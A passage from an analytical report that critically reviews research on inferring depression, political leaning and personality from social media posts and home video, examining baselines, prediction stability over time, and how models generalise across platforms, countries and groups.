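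The transcript result is suspiciously good. Posts from hundreds of emergency patients predicted a recorded diagnosis of depression with an AUC of only 0.69, so it would be surprising if a ten-minute vlog revealed clinical depression about 90% of the time. More likely, many of these vlogs are about living with depression, and the labels largely reflect what the vloggers say about themselves. When Zhu and colleagues removed every sentence containing a depression-related term from the transcripts, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 86.9%. The system was therefore not simply searching for keywords, but a person who describes their illness for ten minutes will also do so in many sentences that don't contain those terms.

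When GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received the same material and answered in one step, they recognised only 22.3% and 28.3% of the vlogs labelled "depression", compared with 69.5% and 60.5% with the full procedure. As with the photographs from Reddit, the low scores may reflect the plain question more than a lack of information in the material. The procedure also suits this dataset, because it rereads only the "not at risk" cases, which can only add diagnoses, and more than half of these vlogs have the label. In the general population, where far fewer people are depressed, the same procedure would produce more false alarms.

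A follow-up, *EDA* (Fu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), explains why pictures and sound predict depression so weakly. Its system looked for nine behaviours that earlier research had linked to depression, including long pauses, slow speech, a lowered head and little head movement. Its labels for these behaviours matched human annotators' labels 91% of the time. The system then compared each vlog with others already labelled "depression" or "not depression". Using only sound and pictures, it classified 68.9% of the D-Vlog videos correctly.

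The system thus detected the behaviours well, but they were poor signs of depression. In D-Vlog, it found a lowered head in 92.9% of the vlogs labelled "depression" and 82.0% of the others. In LMVD, a second collection with 1,823 vlogs from several platforms, the figures were 21.8% and 22.0%. A lowered head was slightly informative in D-Vlog and useless in LMVD, and its frequency depended far more on the collection than on the label. Perhaps people in the two collections held their phones differently. A better model would detect a lowered head more reliably, but a lowered head would still be a poor sign of depression.

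### Which illnesses could everyday footage show?

Some of the conditions in the study of 999 patients can be visible, such as pregnancy, obesity, injuries and skin disorders, and a video might reveal these more directly than posts do. But the AUC of 0.79 for predicting pregnancy from posts probably depended on women writing about being pregnant, so it doesn't indicate how accurately a VLM would recognise pregnancy from a person's appearance. Showing that pregnancy can also be predicted from video would require separate evidence.

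A video may also show objects linked to other conditions, such as an inhaler or an insulin pen. A model that reads labels well could name the medicine, but it would still have to work out whose it is. Suppose Marta, the nurse, has a blood pressure monitor on her worktop. It may be hers, her mother's, or one she uses at work.

Depression, anxiety and psychosis are harder to predict because people notice them mainly through what a person says and does over weeks. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* points out that two people with major depression may not share any symptoms. A kitchen full of unwashed dishes could result from depression, but also from a night shift or a new baby. The findings from posts help little here because they concern words. If Marta talked in her videos as openly as people write on Facebook, a model could use what she said, although a short clip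 contains few words.

Recordings made for medical research also differ from home videos. A doctor looking for signs of Parkinson's disease can ask a patient to tap their fingers or walk across a room while a fixed camera records the movement, whereas someone filming their own kitchen is usually out of view. Clinical recordings can also contain misleading clues. Zhu and colleagues mention research on a well-known set of clinical interviews in which models could use the interviewer's prompts as a shortcut. A model that relied on those prompts wouldn't have them in a home video.

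The older findings on health are evidence that when people talk about their lives at length, their words carry some information about their diagnoses. This probably applies to speech in videos too. The findings can't be used to estimate accuracy on silent or nearly silent footage, though the vlog studies suggest it would be low for depression. The 508-clip benchmark did not include health, and the vlogs show people who chose to talk to an audience, so neither measures how well a VLM can infer illness from footage such as Marta's.

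### Likes that declare a side

In the 2013 study, Likes separated Democrats from Republicans with an AUC of 0.85. Political leaning differs from most of the study's other attributes because some Likes, such as one for the Republican candidate for president, are close to a statement of allegiance. Less explicit Likes, such as those for a church, a newspaper or a country singer, can help a model classify people who follow no politicians.

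Facebook and Twitter also record who is connected to whom. Hinds and Joinson describe homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as useful for prediction. If most of Marta's friends support one party, a model can predict that she does too, even if she has never mentioned politics. A video of her kitchen doesn't include a list of her friends or of the politicians she follows.

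Explicit statements also make political leaning look easier to predict than it is. The drop in accuracy mentioned earlier, from 84% for Twitter users who stated their leaning to 68% for ordinary users, comes from *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, by Cohen and Ruths (2013). Models trained on one group of users also did poorly on other groups, so testing on users who were easy to classify was only part of the problem. The models had learned how politically vocal people write, which differs from how most people write.

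The effect on a published figure can be large. Suppose that 20% of a platform's users state their politics, and that a model is right for 84% of them and 68% of the rest. It would be right for about 71% of all users, but researchers who tested it only on users with a stated leaning would report 84%. If the two sides were equally common, guessing would be right half the time, so the model's advantage over guessing across all users would be 21 points instead of 34.

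A test on video could go wrong in the same way. Researchers who wanted clips with known political labels might search for people who film themselves at rallies or have party posters on their walls. A VLM would do well on those clips by reading the posters, but its score would be little evidence of how well it can predict the politics of people without them.

### Politics in faces

Videos often show a face, which Likes do not, and some research suggests that faces carry political information. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) applied a facial recognition model to photographs of more than a million people from Facebook and a dating website. Given photographs of one liberal and one conservative, the model identified which was which in 72% of pairs, compared with 55% for people. Both figures can be compared with AUCs.

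Conservatives and liberals differ on average in age, gender and ethnicity, and a model can detect all three in a photograph. When Kosinski compared only people who matched on these traits, accuracy fell to 69%, so demographic differences explained little of the result. Self-presentation was a more serious objection, because people choose the expression, glasses, hairstyle and camera angle in their profile photographs. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly in these photographs. A model could predict political leaning from such choices without detecting anything about the face itself.

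To deal with this objection, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang photographed 591 people with neutral expressions under standard laboratory conditions for *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images of expressionless faces* (2024). After they controlled for age, gender and ethnicity, a facial recognition model's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with people's scores on a political questionnaire, compared with 0.21 for human judges. When the model could also use demographic information, its correlation rose to 0.31.

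With the rough conversion used earlier for the Likes results, correlations of 0.22 and 0.31 correspond to AUCs of about 0.60 and 0.64, well below the 69% and 72% for profile photographs. Self-presentation probably accounts for part of the gap, but the laboratory model also had far fewer faces to learn from, so we cannot tell from these two studies how large that part is. Demographic information made a considerable difference in the laboratory study, unlike with the profile photographs.

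Self-presentation need not count as an error in everyday video, because someone who wants to profile strangers will not care whether a correct guess comes from the shape of a jaw or a choice of glasses. But it affects whether the result carries over, because people present themselves differently in a carefully chosen profile photograph than in a casual clip of dinner with friends. The models that predicted political leaning from faces were also trained on faces with known political labels, unlike a general VLM. If the person filming never appears in the video, the findings on faces do not apply to them.

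### Guessing a party from adverts

A test with Facebook adverts is closer to how people use a VLM, because it gave a general model pictures as well as text and did not train it on people whose traits were already known. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) used 435,314 adverts that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers between 2021 and 2023. A browser plug-in collected the adverts, and the volunteers stated their party preference in a questionnaire.

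Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a description of each advert. It then used the descriptions from one browsing session, which contained three to 50 adverts, to predict the user's party preference from five options: Labor, Liberal–National, Greens, other or none. It was right in 35.1% of sessions, compared with 20% for random guessing. When it combined its notes on all of a user's sessions, it was right for 39.9% of users, or 41.6% with added information about Australia.

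Chen and colleagues call the 41.6% "dramatically better than the baselines". One of those baselines gave everyone the most common answer according to national data, and it was right for only 3.1% of the volunteers. That is exactly the share who preferred the Liberal–National Coalition, a major force nationally but the choice of just 28 people in this sample. The most common preference among the volunteers was Labor, which makes for a much harder comparison:

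| Method | Users classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Most common answer nationally | 3.1 |
| Random choice among five options | 20.0 |
| "Labor" for everyone | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, all adverts | 39.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with Australian context | 41.6 |

The model's advantage over always answering "Labor" is therefore between three and five points. The model did vary its answers, and its average F1 score across the five options was about 24% to 26%, compared with 11% for always answering "Labor" and 20% for guessing at random in the sample's own proportions. The adverts contained only a little information about party preference.

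The task was also unusual because 72.5% of the volunteers supported Labor or the Greens, both on the left. The model mostly had to tell supporters of these two parties apart. It might have done better at separating left from right, but the sample had only 28 Coalition supporters, too few to test that.

Chen and colleagues also compared six models with six people on 100 of the sessions. The people, who saw the original adverts, got the party right 25% of the time on average, and the models between 25% and 32%. GPT-5 guessed gender from the same sessions much better than Gemini 2.0 Flash (76% against 60%), but it got the party right only 25% of the time, against 32% for Gemini. With 100 sessions, that seven-point difference could be chance. Still, if stronger models improve on gender and not on party, the likely reason is that a few adverts contain little political information.

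Adverts may even be a better source than home video for predicting private traits. Facebook chooses them using data on a user's behaviour, and until 2022 advertisers could select people by categories related to political beliefs. The objects that appear in home video are not selected using such data.

### What a home video could reveal about politics

One way a VLM could infer political leaning from everyday footage is by recognising an explicit sign, such as a campaign leaflet on the fridge or a flag in the garden. General models are good at reading text and recognising symbols, so this should often work when the sign is clear, but mainly for people who display their politics. A leaflet may also mean only that somebody delivered it to the house.

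Without such a sign, the model could guess the person's age, occupation and location and then choose the party that such people tend to support. Both steps are uncertain. Qwen-VL-Max got occupation and location right in little more than a third of the clips it answered, and even nurses of the same age in the same town vote for different parties. If Marta disagrees politically with most people like her, this method will get her party wrong however well the model recognises her job.

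The AUC of 0.85 for Likes should not serve as an estimate for everyday video, because most home footage lacks much of what makes Likes politically informative, such as direct endorsements. The results for ordinary Twitter users, standardised photographs and adverts are much weaker than those for people who openly take sides. These weaker results make it plausible that a VLM could do somewhat better than guessing, but the 508-clip benchmark had no questions about politics, so it does not measure how much better.

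## Does the same person get the same result at another time?

Studies usually measure accuracy with one prediction per person. A model may make a different prediction if it receives a second batch of posts or a second video from the same person. Researchers have measured this variation for Facebook posts and recorded interviews, and the results show what to expect from everyday video.

### Posts from different half-years

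Park and colleagues tested this on the Facebook users they had kept out of training. They sorted these users' messages into four half-year blocks, from July 2009 to June 2011, and made a separate prediction from each block in which a user had written at least 1,000 words. They then correlated the predictions for every pair of blocks, with 331 to 1,424 people per pair.

| Trait | Consecutive blocks (average) | First and third blocks |
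|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Extraversion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Agreeableness | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Neuroticism | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| All five | 0.70 | 0.66 |

For the first and last blocks, which were at least a year apart, the average fell to 0.61.

No message appeared in more than one block, so this is a fairly strict test. Predictions from Likes would pass a similar test more easily because Likes accumulate. Most of the Likes on Marta's list in September were already there in March, so a model would make similar predictions from both lists even if her recent Likes were quite different from her earlier ones.

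Park and colleagues describe their predictions as about as stable as questionnaire scores. Their average stability is in the lower part of the usual range for questionnaires (0.65 to 0.85), and the figure for neuroticism is just below that range. Questionnaire scores are also more stable over shorter intervals, so the comparison depends on how long people waited before retaking the questionnaire.

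The decline over time makes it possible to estimate how much of the disagreement is noise and how much is change. Assume that the noise in one block is unrelated to the noise in the others, and that whatever the model picks up changes at a steady rate. Let R be the correlation between two blocks written at the same time, and s the factor by which the correlation shrinks with each half-year. Then

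R × s = 0.70 for consecutive blocks

R × s² = 0.655 for blocks with one other block between them

which gives s ≈ 0.94 and R ≈ 0.75. For the first and last blocks, these values predict a correlation of R × s³ ≈ 0.61, which matches the result. By this estimate, about a quarter of the variation in predictions from a single block is noise, while real change reduces the correlation by only about 6% per half-year. The estimate is rough because each pair of blocks involved a different set of people. The change may also have little to do with personality, since a new job or a new circle of friends can alter what someone writes about.

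In *Latent Human Traits in the Language of Social Media*, Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2017) tested the stability of traits that they derived from language itself, without a personality questionnaire. They analyzed the messages of 49,139 American Facebook users with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of words whose use tends to rise and fall together across people. This gave five dimensions of language use. Users' scores on four of them were fairly stable across half-year periods. Scores on the fifth, which involved words such as "paste", "status" and "repost", were not stable, and the researchers think this dimension captured the temporary state of being new to Facebook. A single batch of posts could not have shown which dimensions were stable.

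### Stable but wrong

The stable predictions in the study by Park and colleagues correlated only 0.38 with people's own questionnaires. An invented example shows how stable predictions can have such a low correlation. Suppose 15% of the variation in a model's scores comes from the trait it is meant to measure, 55% from other lasting characteristics of the person, and 30% from noise. The trait and the other lasting characteristics also affect the next batch of posts, so the scores from the two batches correlate at 0.15 + 0.55 = 0.70. Only the trait makes the scores accurate, so their correlation with it is √0.15, or about 0.39.

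Swearing is a likely example of such a lasting characteristic. The model lowered its conscientiousness score for people who swore. A punctual person who swore a lot in 2009 probably still did in 2011, so the model would score that person too low in every block. One of the four stable dimensions that Kulkarni and colleagues found also involved swear words. Its strongest correlation with any Big Five trait was −0.29, with conscientiousness, so it mostly measured something else.

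In videos, the background can have the same effect. Say Marta films all her clips in a bedroom where the previous tenant left shelves full of books. A model that treats books as a sign of openness will give her a high score in March, in September and a year later. Her scores will be stable partly because the background stays the same. If she moves to a flat with bare walls, her score will drop even though her personality hasn't changed.

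Giving a model exactly the same material several times is an even weaker test. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* used transcripts of interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The researchers gave a small OpenAI model the same transcripts three times and measured agreement between the runs with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when every run gives each person the same score. It ranged from 0.81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness. But in the study's main comparison of three models, the highest correlation with people's own conscientiousness scores was 0.25, and no model got above 0.15 for any other trait. The questionnaire had only two items per trait, which probably lowered these correlations, but the model's perfect consistency on conscientiousness still isn't evidence that its scores were correct.

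A model's scores for the same person can be stable but inaccurate. If they vary widely from one week to the next, however, most of them must be far from that person's lasting trait. Reducing this noise is therefore worthwhile, and the usual way is to use more material.

### How much material is enough?

Kosinski and colleagues tested how the number of Likes affects accuracy, using 500 users who had at least 300 Likes each. They predicted gender, age and openness from random selections of one to 300 Likes. Even a single Like gave some information. Accuracy rose with more Likes, but each extra Like helped less than the one before. Few people have as many as 300 Likes, since the median user in the whole study had 68.

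The later paper *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* compared a model with human judges. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the model needed 10 Likes to judge someone's personality better than a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The doubts about that study's accuracy figures also apply to these well-known thresholds. The thresholds are also a poor guide to other kinds of data, because nobody knows how many seconds of video carry as much information as one Like.

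More text does not always improve predictions. In the study of interview transcripts, the researchers also varied how much of each interview the model received. With about 100 words, most correlations between the model's scores and the questionnaires were below 0.06. With about 1,000 words, they rose to 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness. The full transcript gave lower correlations than the 1,000-word version, and the model's scores were further from people's own scores for several traits. A model that has not been trained on labelled data about people may gain little from text beyond a certain length.

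The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, describes how quantity reduces noise. Let r be the reliability of a score from one clip, meaning the share of the variation in scores that is not noise. Under certain conditions, r is also the correlation between the scores from two clips of the same person. The average of k clips then has a reliability of

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

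The formula works because errors in different clips partly cancel out. One clip may make Marta seem more outgoing than she is and the next less outgoing, while whatever is constant about her affects every clip in the same direction.

In the following invented example, a single clip has a reliability of 0.2. The last column assumes that the average of an unlimited number of clips would correlate at 0.40 with people's questionnaire scores.

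| Clips averaged | Reliability | Correlation with questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.38 |

Going from one clip to ten nearly doubles the correlation with the questionnaire, but going from ten to 50 adds only 0.04. Returns diminished with Likes too. The correlation never exceeds 0.40, however many clips are used, because averaging removes only random error. It would not remove a consistent error, such as rating people as more extraverted because they speak fluently.

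A reliability of 0.2 may seem very low for one clip, but the results from Facebook posts suggest that it is realistic. The formula also works for parts of a text. If a block of 1,000 words has a reliability of 0.75, as estimated above, then 60 words, about as many as a person could say in a 26-second clip, would have a reliability of

0.06 × 0.75 / (1 − 0.94 × 0.75) ≈ 0.15

Many of the blocks contained more than 1,000 words, so the true figure for 60 words of Facebook text is probably lower. A clip also contains pictures, which could raise its reliability, but many clips contain no speech.

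### Ten clips from one kitchen

The Spearman–Brown formula holds only if the errors in different clips are independent. In clips from the same home they often aren't, because the same furniture, wall or view can mislead the model every time. Clips from a single day may also share a mood, an outfit, the weather or a visiting relative. Ten clips of one birthday party therefore give a much less reliable prediction than ten clips from different months.

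Suppose 20% of the variation in single-clip scores comes from the person's trait, 30% from the home and 50% from details of the individual clip. Averaging ten clips of a person, each from a different place, reduces the home's part from 30 to 3 and the clip's part from 50 to 5. The trait then accounts for 20 / (20 + 3 + 5), or 71%, of the variation in the averaged scores, the same as in the table above.

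If all ten clips come from the same home, averaging reduces only the clip-to-clip variance, from 50 to 5. The trait's share is then 20 / (20 + 30 + 5), or 36%. But scores from a second set of ten clips from that home would correlate with the first set at (20 + 30) / 55, or 0.91. A researcher who saw only the 0.91 might conclude that the model measured the trait very well, although nearly two thirds of the variation in its scores would be unrelated to the trait.

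In the wearable-camera benchmark by Li and colleagues, combining a wearer's clips improved predictions of gender but not of race or age. Shared errors could also explain this difference.

### Interviews recorded twice

The retest results for video come mainly from automated interviews, in which people answer set questions on camera. Hickman and colleagues applied their models to another 99 people, who were each interviewed twice. They report mixed evidence of reliability for the models trained on observers' ratings and little for the models trained on questionnaires.

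SIOP, a professional society for organisational psychologists, gives a somewhat different impression in its *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, which reports that the two kinds of model had similar test-retest reliability on average. If so, the models trained on questionnaires are another case of stability without accuracy, because they predicted questionnaire scores very poorly.

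Within each kind of model, however, the traits predicted most accurately also had the most stable predictions. These were extraversion and conscientiousness for models trained on observers' ratings, and neuroticism for models trained on questionnaires. This fits the idea that noise limits accuracy.

According to Hickman and colleagues, interview scores are often unstable because people practise and improve, their mood and anxiety vary, and they may describe different events the second time. A better model could not remove these differences, because the two recordings contain different behaviour.

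*Beyond traditional interviews* covered a longer interval, seven months. Its algorithm was "somewhat stable" but fell short of the usual standards for reliability. It explained 32% of the variation in observers' ratings of extraversion and conscientiousness, and 12% of the variation in people's own scores. If these percentages are squared correlations, 12% corresponds to r = 0.35, much better than Hickman and colleagues achieved for these traits and close to the results from Facebook data. The algorithm did better when the question was relevant to the trait, an advantage that home video lacks.

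The highest retest correlation, an average of 0.72, comes from *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments*, whose models scored job competencies rather than personality. Scores for different competencies correlated at 0.58 on average, not much below the 0.66 between two measures of the same competency. Much of what remained stable may therefore have been a general impression of how well someone interviews.

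All these systems used models built for interviews. *Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews?* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the answers of 685 people and found that the models' test-retest reliability was insufficient. Both models are now old, so this finding is weak evidence about current ones.

Interviews also keep constant many things that vary in everyday footage. Someone's home videos might show cooking one week and a mountain lake the next, so predictions from them should vary more than predictions from interviews, unless the person always films in the same room.

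### Several clips of the same person

The 508-clip benchmark could support a retest, because its 58 contributors supplied nearly nine clips each on average. But Zhang and colleagues scored each clip separately and do not report how often a model gave the same answer for different clips from one contributor. Each human judge saw only one clip from any contributor, so the judges could not compare clips of the same person.

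How consistently a model judges the same person across clips would considerably affect what someone could learn from a whole account. Qwen-VL-Max answered about three quarters of all clips, or roughly seven out of nine, and was right about gender in 79% of those. If its errors were independent and equally likely for everyone, the majority of seven answers would be right for about 96% of people. If it misjudged the same people in every clip, the majority would be right for only 79%. The published accuracy is compatible with either case.

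Clip length had only a weak effect in the benchmark, accounting for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy was about nine percentage points higher for clips of more than 40 seconds than for clips of 20 to 40 seconds, but not significantly higher than for clips of less than 20 seconds. If the extra seconds themselves helped, the shortest clips should have had the lowest accuracy. Another half-minute of the same kitchen mostly repeats what the clip has already shown, so it adds much less than a new clip from another place.

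The model was not more accurate on clips with more types of object either. Accuracy was 41.8% for clips with at most two types of recognisable object, 28.8% for those with three to five, and 33.4% for those with more than eight. The subject of the video made a much larger difference. The model chose the right age band in 80% of fashion videos, but in only about 22% of videos about pets or travel. If Marta posts a video of a new coat and another of her cat, the model may well get her age right in the first and wrong in the second.

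### Why a second answer may differ

When a VLM gives two different answers about someone, the cause may be random variation in its output, a difference between the clips or a change in the person. Researchers could separate these causes by making three comparisons:

| Comparison | What could make the answers differ |
|---|---|
| The same clip, submitted twice | Random variation in the model's answers |
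| Two clips from the same week, filmed in different places | Random variation and different footage |
| Two clips from different years, filmed in similar places | Random variation, remaining differences in the footage and changes in the person |

The temperature setting matters for the first comparison because it controls how often a model picks a less likely continuation instead of the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.7, which allows some variation, and do not report any repeat runs. A difference of a few points between two conditions in their results could therefore come partly from this randomness.

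The high agreement between runs on interview transcripts suggests that random variation can be small. It may be larger when a model has to choose one of 22 occupations from half a minute of video than when it rates a long interview from 1 to 5. When there is little evidence, the model may give several occupations nearly equal probabilities, so small random differences can change its answer.

Lowering the temperature or averaging several runs, as Peters and Matz did with Facebook posts, makes the results more repeatable. Neither helps if the model misunderstands the clip, because it will repeat the mistake in every run. Even without randomness, rewording the question or switching to a newer version of the model may change the answer.

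A model's answer should sometimes change because the trait itself has changed. Kosinski and colleagues suggested that Likes predicted relationship status less well than gender partly because relationships change over time. The video benchmark tested marital status at the time each clip was published. If Marta was single in March and had a partner by September, a model that gave the same answer for both months would be consistent but wrong about one of them. For gender, however, two different answers almost always mean that one is a mistake.

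Personality changes slowly. Predictions from Facebook posts also reflect changes in what people write about, yet the agreement between predictions for the same person at different times fell by only about 6% per half-year. So if a model rates Marta as very extraverted in March and very introverted in September, the most likely explanation is that the two clips show different situations or that the model's scores are noisy.

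## Do the results hold for other people, platforms and models?

A model that predicts traits from Likes relies on how each Like correlated with those traits among its training volunteers when researchers collected the data. Those correlations may be different in another country or ten years later.

Suppose that 60% of conservatives and 20% of liberals in one country Like a certain singer. If the two groups are the same size, someone who Likes the singer has a 75% chance of being conservative. The general rule is

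odds after seeing the Like = odds before × (share of conservatives who Like the singer ÷ share of liberals who do)

In a second country, the singer may be equally popular among liberals and conservatives. The ratio is then 1 and the Like carries no information, but a model from the first country would still count it as strong evidence. In a third country, the ratio may still be 3, but only 10% of people are conservative. The Like then raises the odds of being conservative from 1:9 to 3:9, a 25% chance, while the model still gives 75%. The model would rank people as well as before, so its AUC would not change, but most of the people it labelled conservative would be liberals.

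Researchers can correct both errors by refitting the model if they can find local people whose politics they know. Without such people, they may not notice the errors. Links with no obvious explanation, such as the one between "Curly Fries" and intelligence, are probably the most fragile, because they may depend on who happened to share a page.

### Depression models on other platforms and in other countries

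Research on depression gives the clearest examples of such failures. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) tested depression classifiers on several social media platforms and found a "substantial loss" in performance when they moved a classifier from one platform to another. They also found unreliable confounding factors that can lead researchers to overestimate how well a classifier works.

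A change of country can do similar damage even when the platform and the language stay the same. Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, trained two kinds of model on two widely used Twitter datasets. One was logistic regression on word frequencies, and the other was MentalLongformer, a language model adapted to mental health text. They tested both on 531 users who wrote mainly in English, about half of whom had disclosed depression. The users came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia (the "Global North"), and from India, Nigeria, the Philippines and South Africa (the "Global South"). These are the F1 scores:

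| Model and training data | Same dataset | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 897 users | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Logistic regression, 3,040 users | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| MentalLongformer, 897 users | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| MentalLongformer, 3,040 users | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Every model did worse in the Global South than in the Global North, but the scores were poor in both. The best model barely beat the F1 of about 0.67 that it would get by answering "depressed" for everyone, since about half of the test users had disclosed depression. Part of the drop may come from a change in how depression was defined. The training data relied on people who wrote that they had a diagnosis, whereas the search for test users included phrases such as "I'm depressed".

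F1 also doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. The best model recognised 90% of the depressed users in the Global North and 48% in the Global South. If each region had about as many comparison users as depressed users, the published scores imply that it also wrongly flagged about 76% of the comparison users in the North and 24% in the South. So it labelled Northern users "depressed" much more often, whether or not they were, and was no better at telling depressed users from comparison users there. Using a different cut-off for each region might therefore remove much of the gap between regions for this model. The models trained on the smaller dataset did separate depressed from comparison users better in the North, so a new cut-off would not be enough for them.

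The results for single countries are too uncertain to rank, because only 15 of the depressed users were in Nigeria and 19 in India. Ali and colleagues write that all their models struggled with users from these two countries, but the best model scored higher for India (F1 of 0.70) than for the United States (0.64). When they read the posts of misclassified users, they found some who switched between English and another language, which none of the users in the North did. They also noticed that "god" was among the most common words in the South and "work" in the North.

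### Does depression sound the same in everyone's posts?

Groups within one country can also differ. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) studied the Facebook posts of 868 Americans, half Black and half white, matched on age and gender. Everyone completed the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire on depression symptoms.

White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often. This is one of the best-established links between language and depression, and Eichstaedt and colleagues also found it in emergency patients' posts. Black participants showed no such link. They used these words more than white participants overall, whatever their depression score, so a model that treats frequent use of "I" as a sign of depression would tend to overestimate their depression. Rai and colleagues note that *Gender and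 Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021) had already found first-person pronouns unrelated to depression in people of colour. Five of the 23 groups of negative words linked to depression, including words about worthlessness and not belonging, were also linked to it only among white participants.

The researchers then trained separate models on each group and tested both models on both groups. The correlations with depression scores were:

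| Training group | Tested on white participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Training on Black participants made no difference, so the problem is not only that the first model had learned from the wrong people. With about 434 people in each group, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.31 to 0.47 for the 0.39 and 0.04 to 0.22 for the 0.13 below "Black participants", so chance does not explain the gap.

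Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black people, or may show in features they did not measure, such as tone or rate of speech. In *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) objects that Facebook posts are highly public. People who expect prejudice may keep their distress for private conversations, in which case the result reflects what people share on Facebook more than how depression affects their language. This explanation seems more plausible, and it would also apply to video, because people choose which clips to publish.

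In *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang (2024) questions the results for a different reason. The model trained on Black participants did better on white participants (0.20) than on Black ones (0.13), whereas models normally do best on the group they were trained on. But with samples of this size, the difference could easily be chance. It could also arise if both groups share some signs of depression that are stronger in white people's posts. Wang's other criticism is more convincing. The researchers used a small language model without adapting it to the task, so a stronger model might find signs that theirs missed. Merchant and colleagues predicted recorded depression better than chance from the posts of a mostly Black group of patients, so such posts can contain some information about it.

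### How quickly do models go out of date?

Language changes over time, and so do the things people Like. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, distinguish whether an old model gets worse as time passes from whether a model trained on newer data would do better. The answers can differ, since an old model may perform as well as it did before while a newly trained one performs better.

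They tested this on four tasks, including judging whether a product review is positive and finding names in tweets. They trained each model on data from one period and tested it only on data from later periods. Models trained from scratch did much worse on the later data. Models first pre-trained on large amounts of general text did not deteriorate on every task, though retraining on recent data still improved them. Kosinski and colleagues' regression on Likes resembles the first kind, because its only information about a band was which volunteers had Liked it.

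Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, compared ten pre-trained models on five Twitter tasks. They trained each model once on tweets from before the test period only, and once on a mixture of the same size that included tweets from the test period. The average loss from using only older tweets was:

| Task | Loss (points) | End of training period | Test period |
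|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 4.5 | 3 March 2015 | 4 to 14 March 2015 |
| Finding names | 2.4 | August 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 |
| Working out which thing a name refers to | 1.7 | August 2021 | August to November 2021 |
| Identifying the topic | 0.8 | August 2020 | September 2020 to August 2021 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | −0.1 | December 2016 | 2018 |

The largest loss came with a gap of days, and the task with a gap of more than a year showed no loss. So the length of the gap matters less than whether the task depends on particular people and events. The hate speech tweets came from searches for specific events, so a new event brought new names. Part of the loss on hate speech also came from a change in the share of hateful tweets, as in the example of the country with few conservatives. General pre-training on text from the test period did not reliably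 help.

If the same holds for private traits, predictions of political leaning should lose accuracy fastest, because they depend on candidates, parties and slogans. Agarwal and Nenkova cite earlier work in which the words that mark political ideology changed over time. Signs of extraversion such as "party" probably stay predictive for longer. However, none of these tasks involved predicting a person's traits, so we can't use the figures to estimate how much accuracy the 2013 Likes model has lost.

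The labels that researchers train models on can also become outdated. *Then and Now* (2022) points out that depression datasets often use one disclosed diagnosis to label posts from a period of variable length. Someone who was depressed in 2015 may have recovered by 2018, but their later posts still count as examples of depression.

### What changes when nobody fits the model

A zero-shot VLM avoids the most direct of these failures. It is not fitted to one platform's Likes, so it does not depend on a page that has disappeared or that few people in another country have heard of. It can also recognise a hospital rota in many languages. The wearable-camera results on gender and race are consistent with this, since only the specially trained models got worse on new footage.

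But the associations a VLM has learned from its general training can be wrong locally. Many married people in Germany wear their wedding ring on the right hand. A model that has mostly seen rings on left hands may conclude that a German woman with a bare left hand is single. It has probably read about the German custom, but to use that knowledge it has to work out that the clip is from Germany and connect this to the custom. Researchers using a fitted model would discover the error when they collected data from local people to refit it. Somebody who just asks a VLM about a stranger has no local data that would reveal the error.

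General training also ends at some date. A phone that was expensive at that date may be a cheap second-hand model by the time it appears on Marta's worktop, and a leaflet on her fridge may come from a political party founded later. The results on pre-trained language models suggest that broad training helps somewhat to keep a model accurate on newer data. Those results apply here only by analogy, because researchers had fitted all those models to labelled examples, and Ushio and Camacho-Collados deliberately left out zero-shot models such as GPT-4.

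An average score can also hide differences between groups. Zhang and colleagues originally recruited 39 women and 24 men for the video benchmark. If the clips split in the same proportion and Qwen-VL-Max answered equally often for both, its 79% accuracy on gender could mean 79% for each group, or 90% for women and 61% for men. In the second case, it would profile women fairly well but men poorly. GPT-4 exaggerated the difference in agreeableness between women and men when it rated Facebook users, which shows that a general model can make errors that differ between groups without any fitting.

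### Who made the 508 clips, and who judged them?

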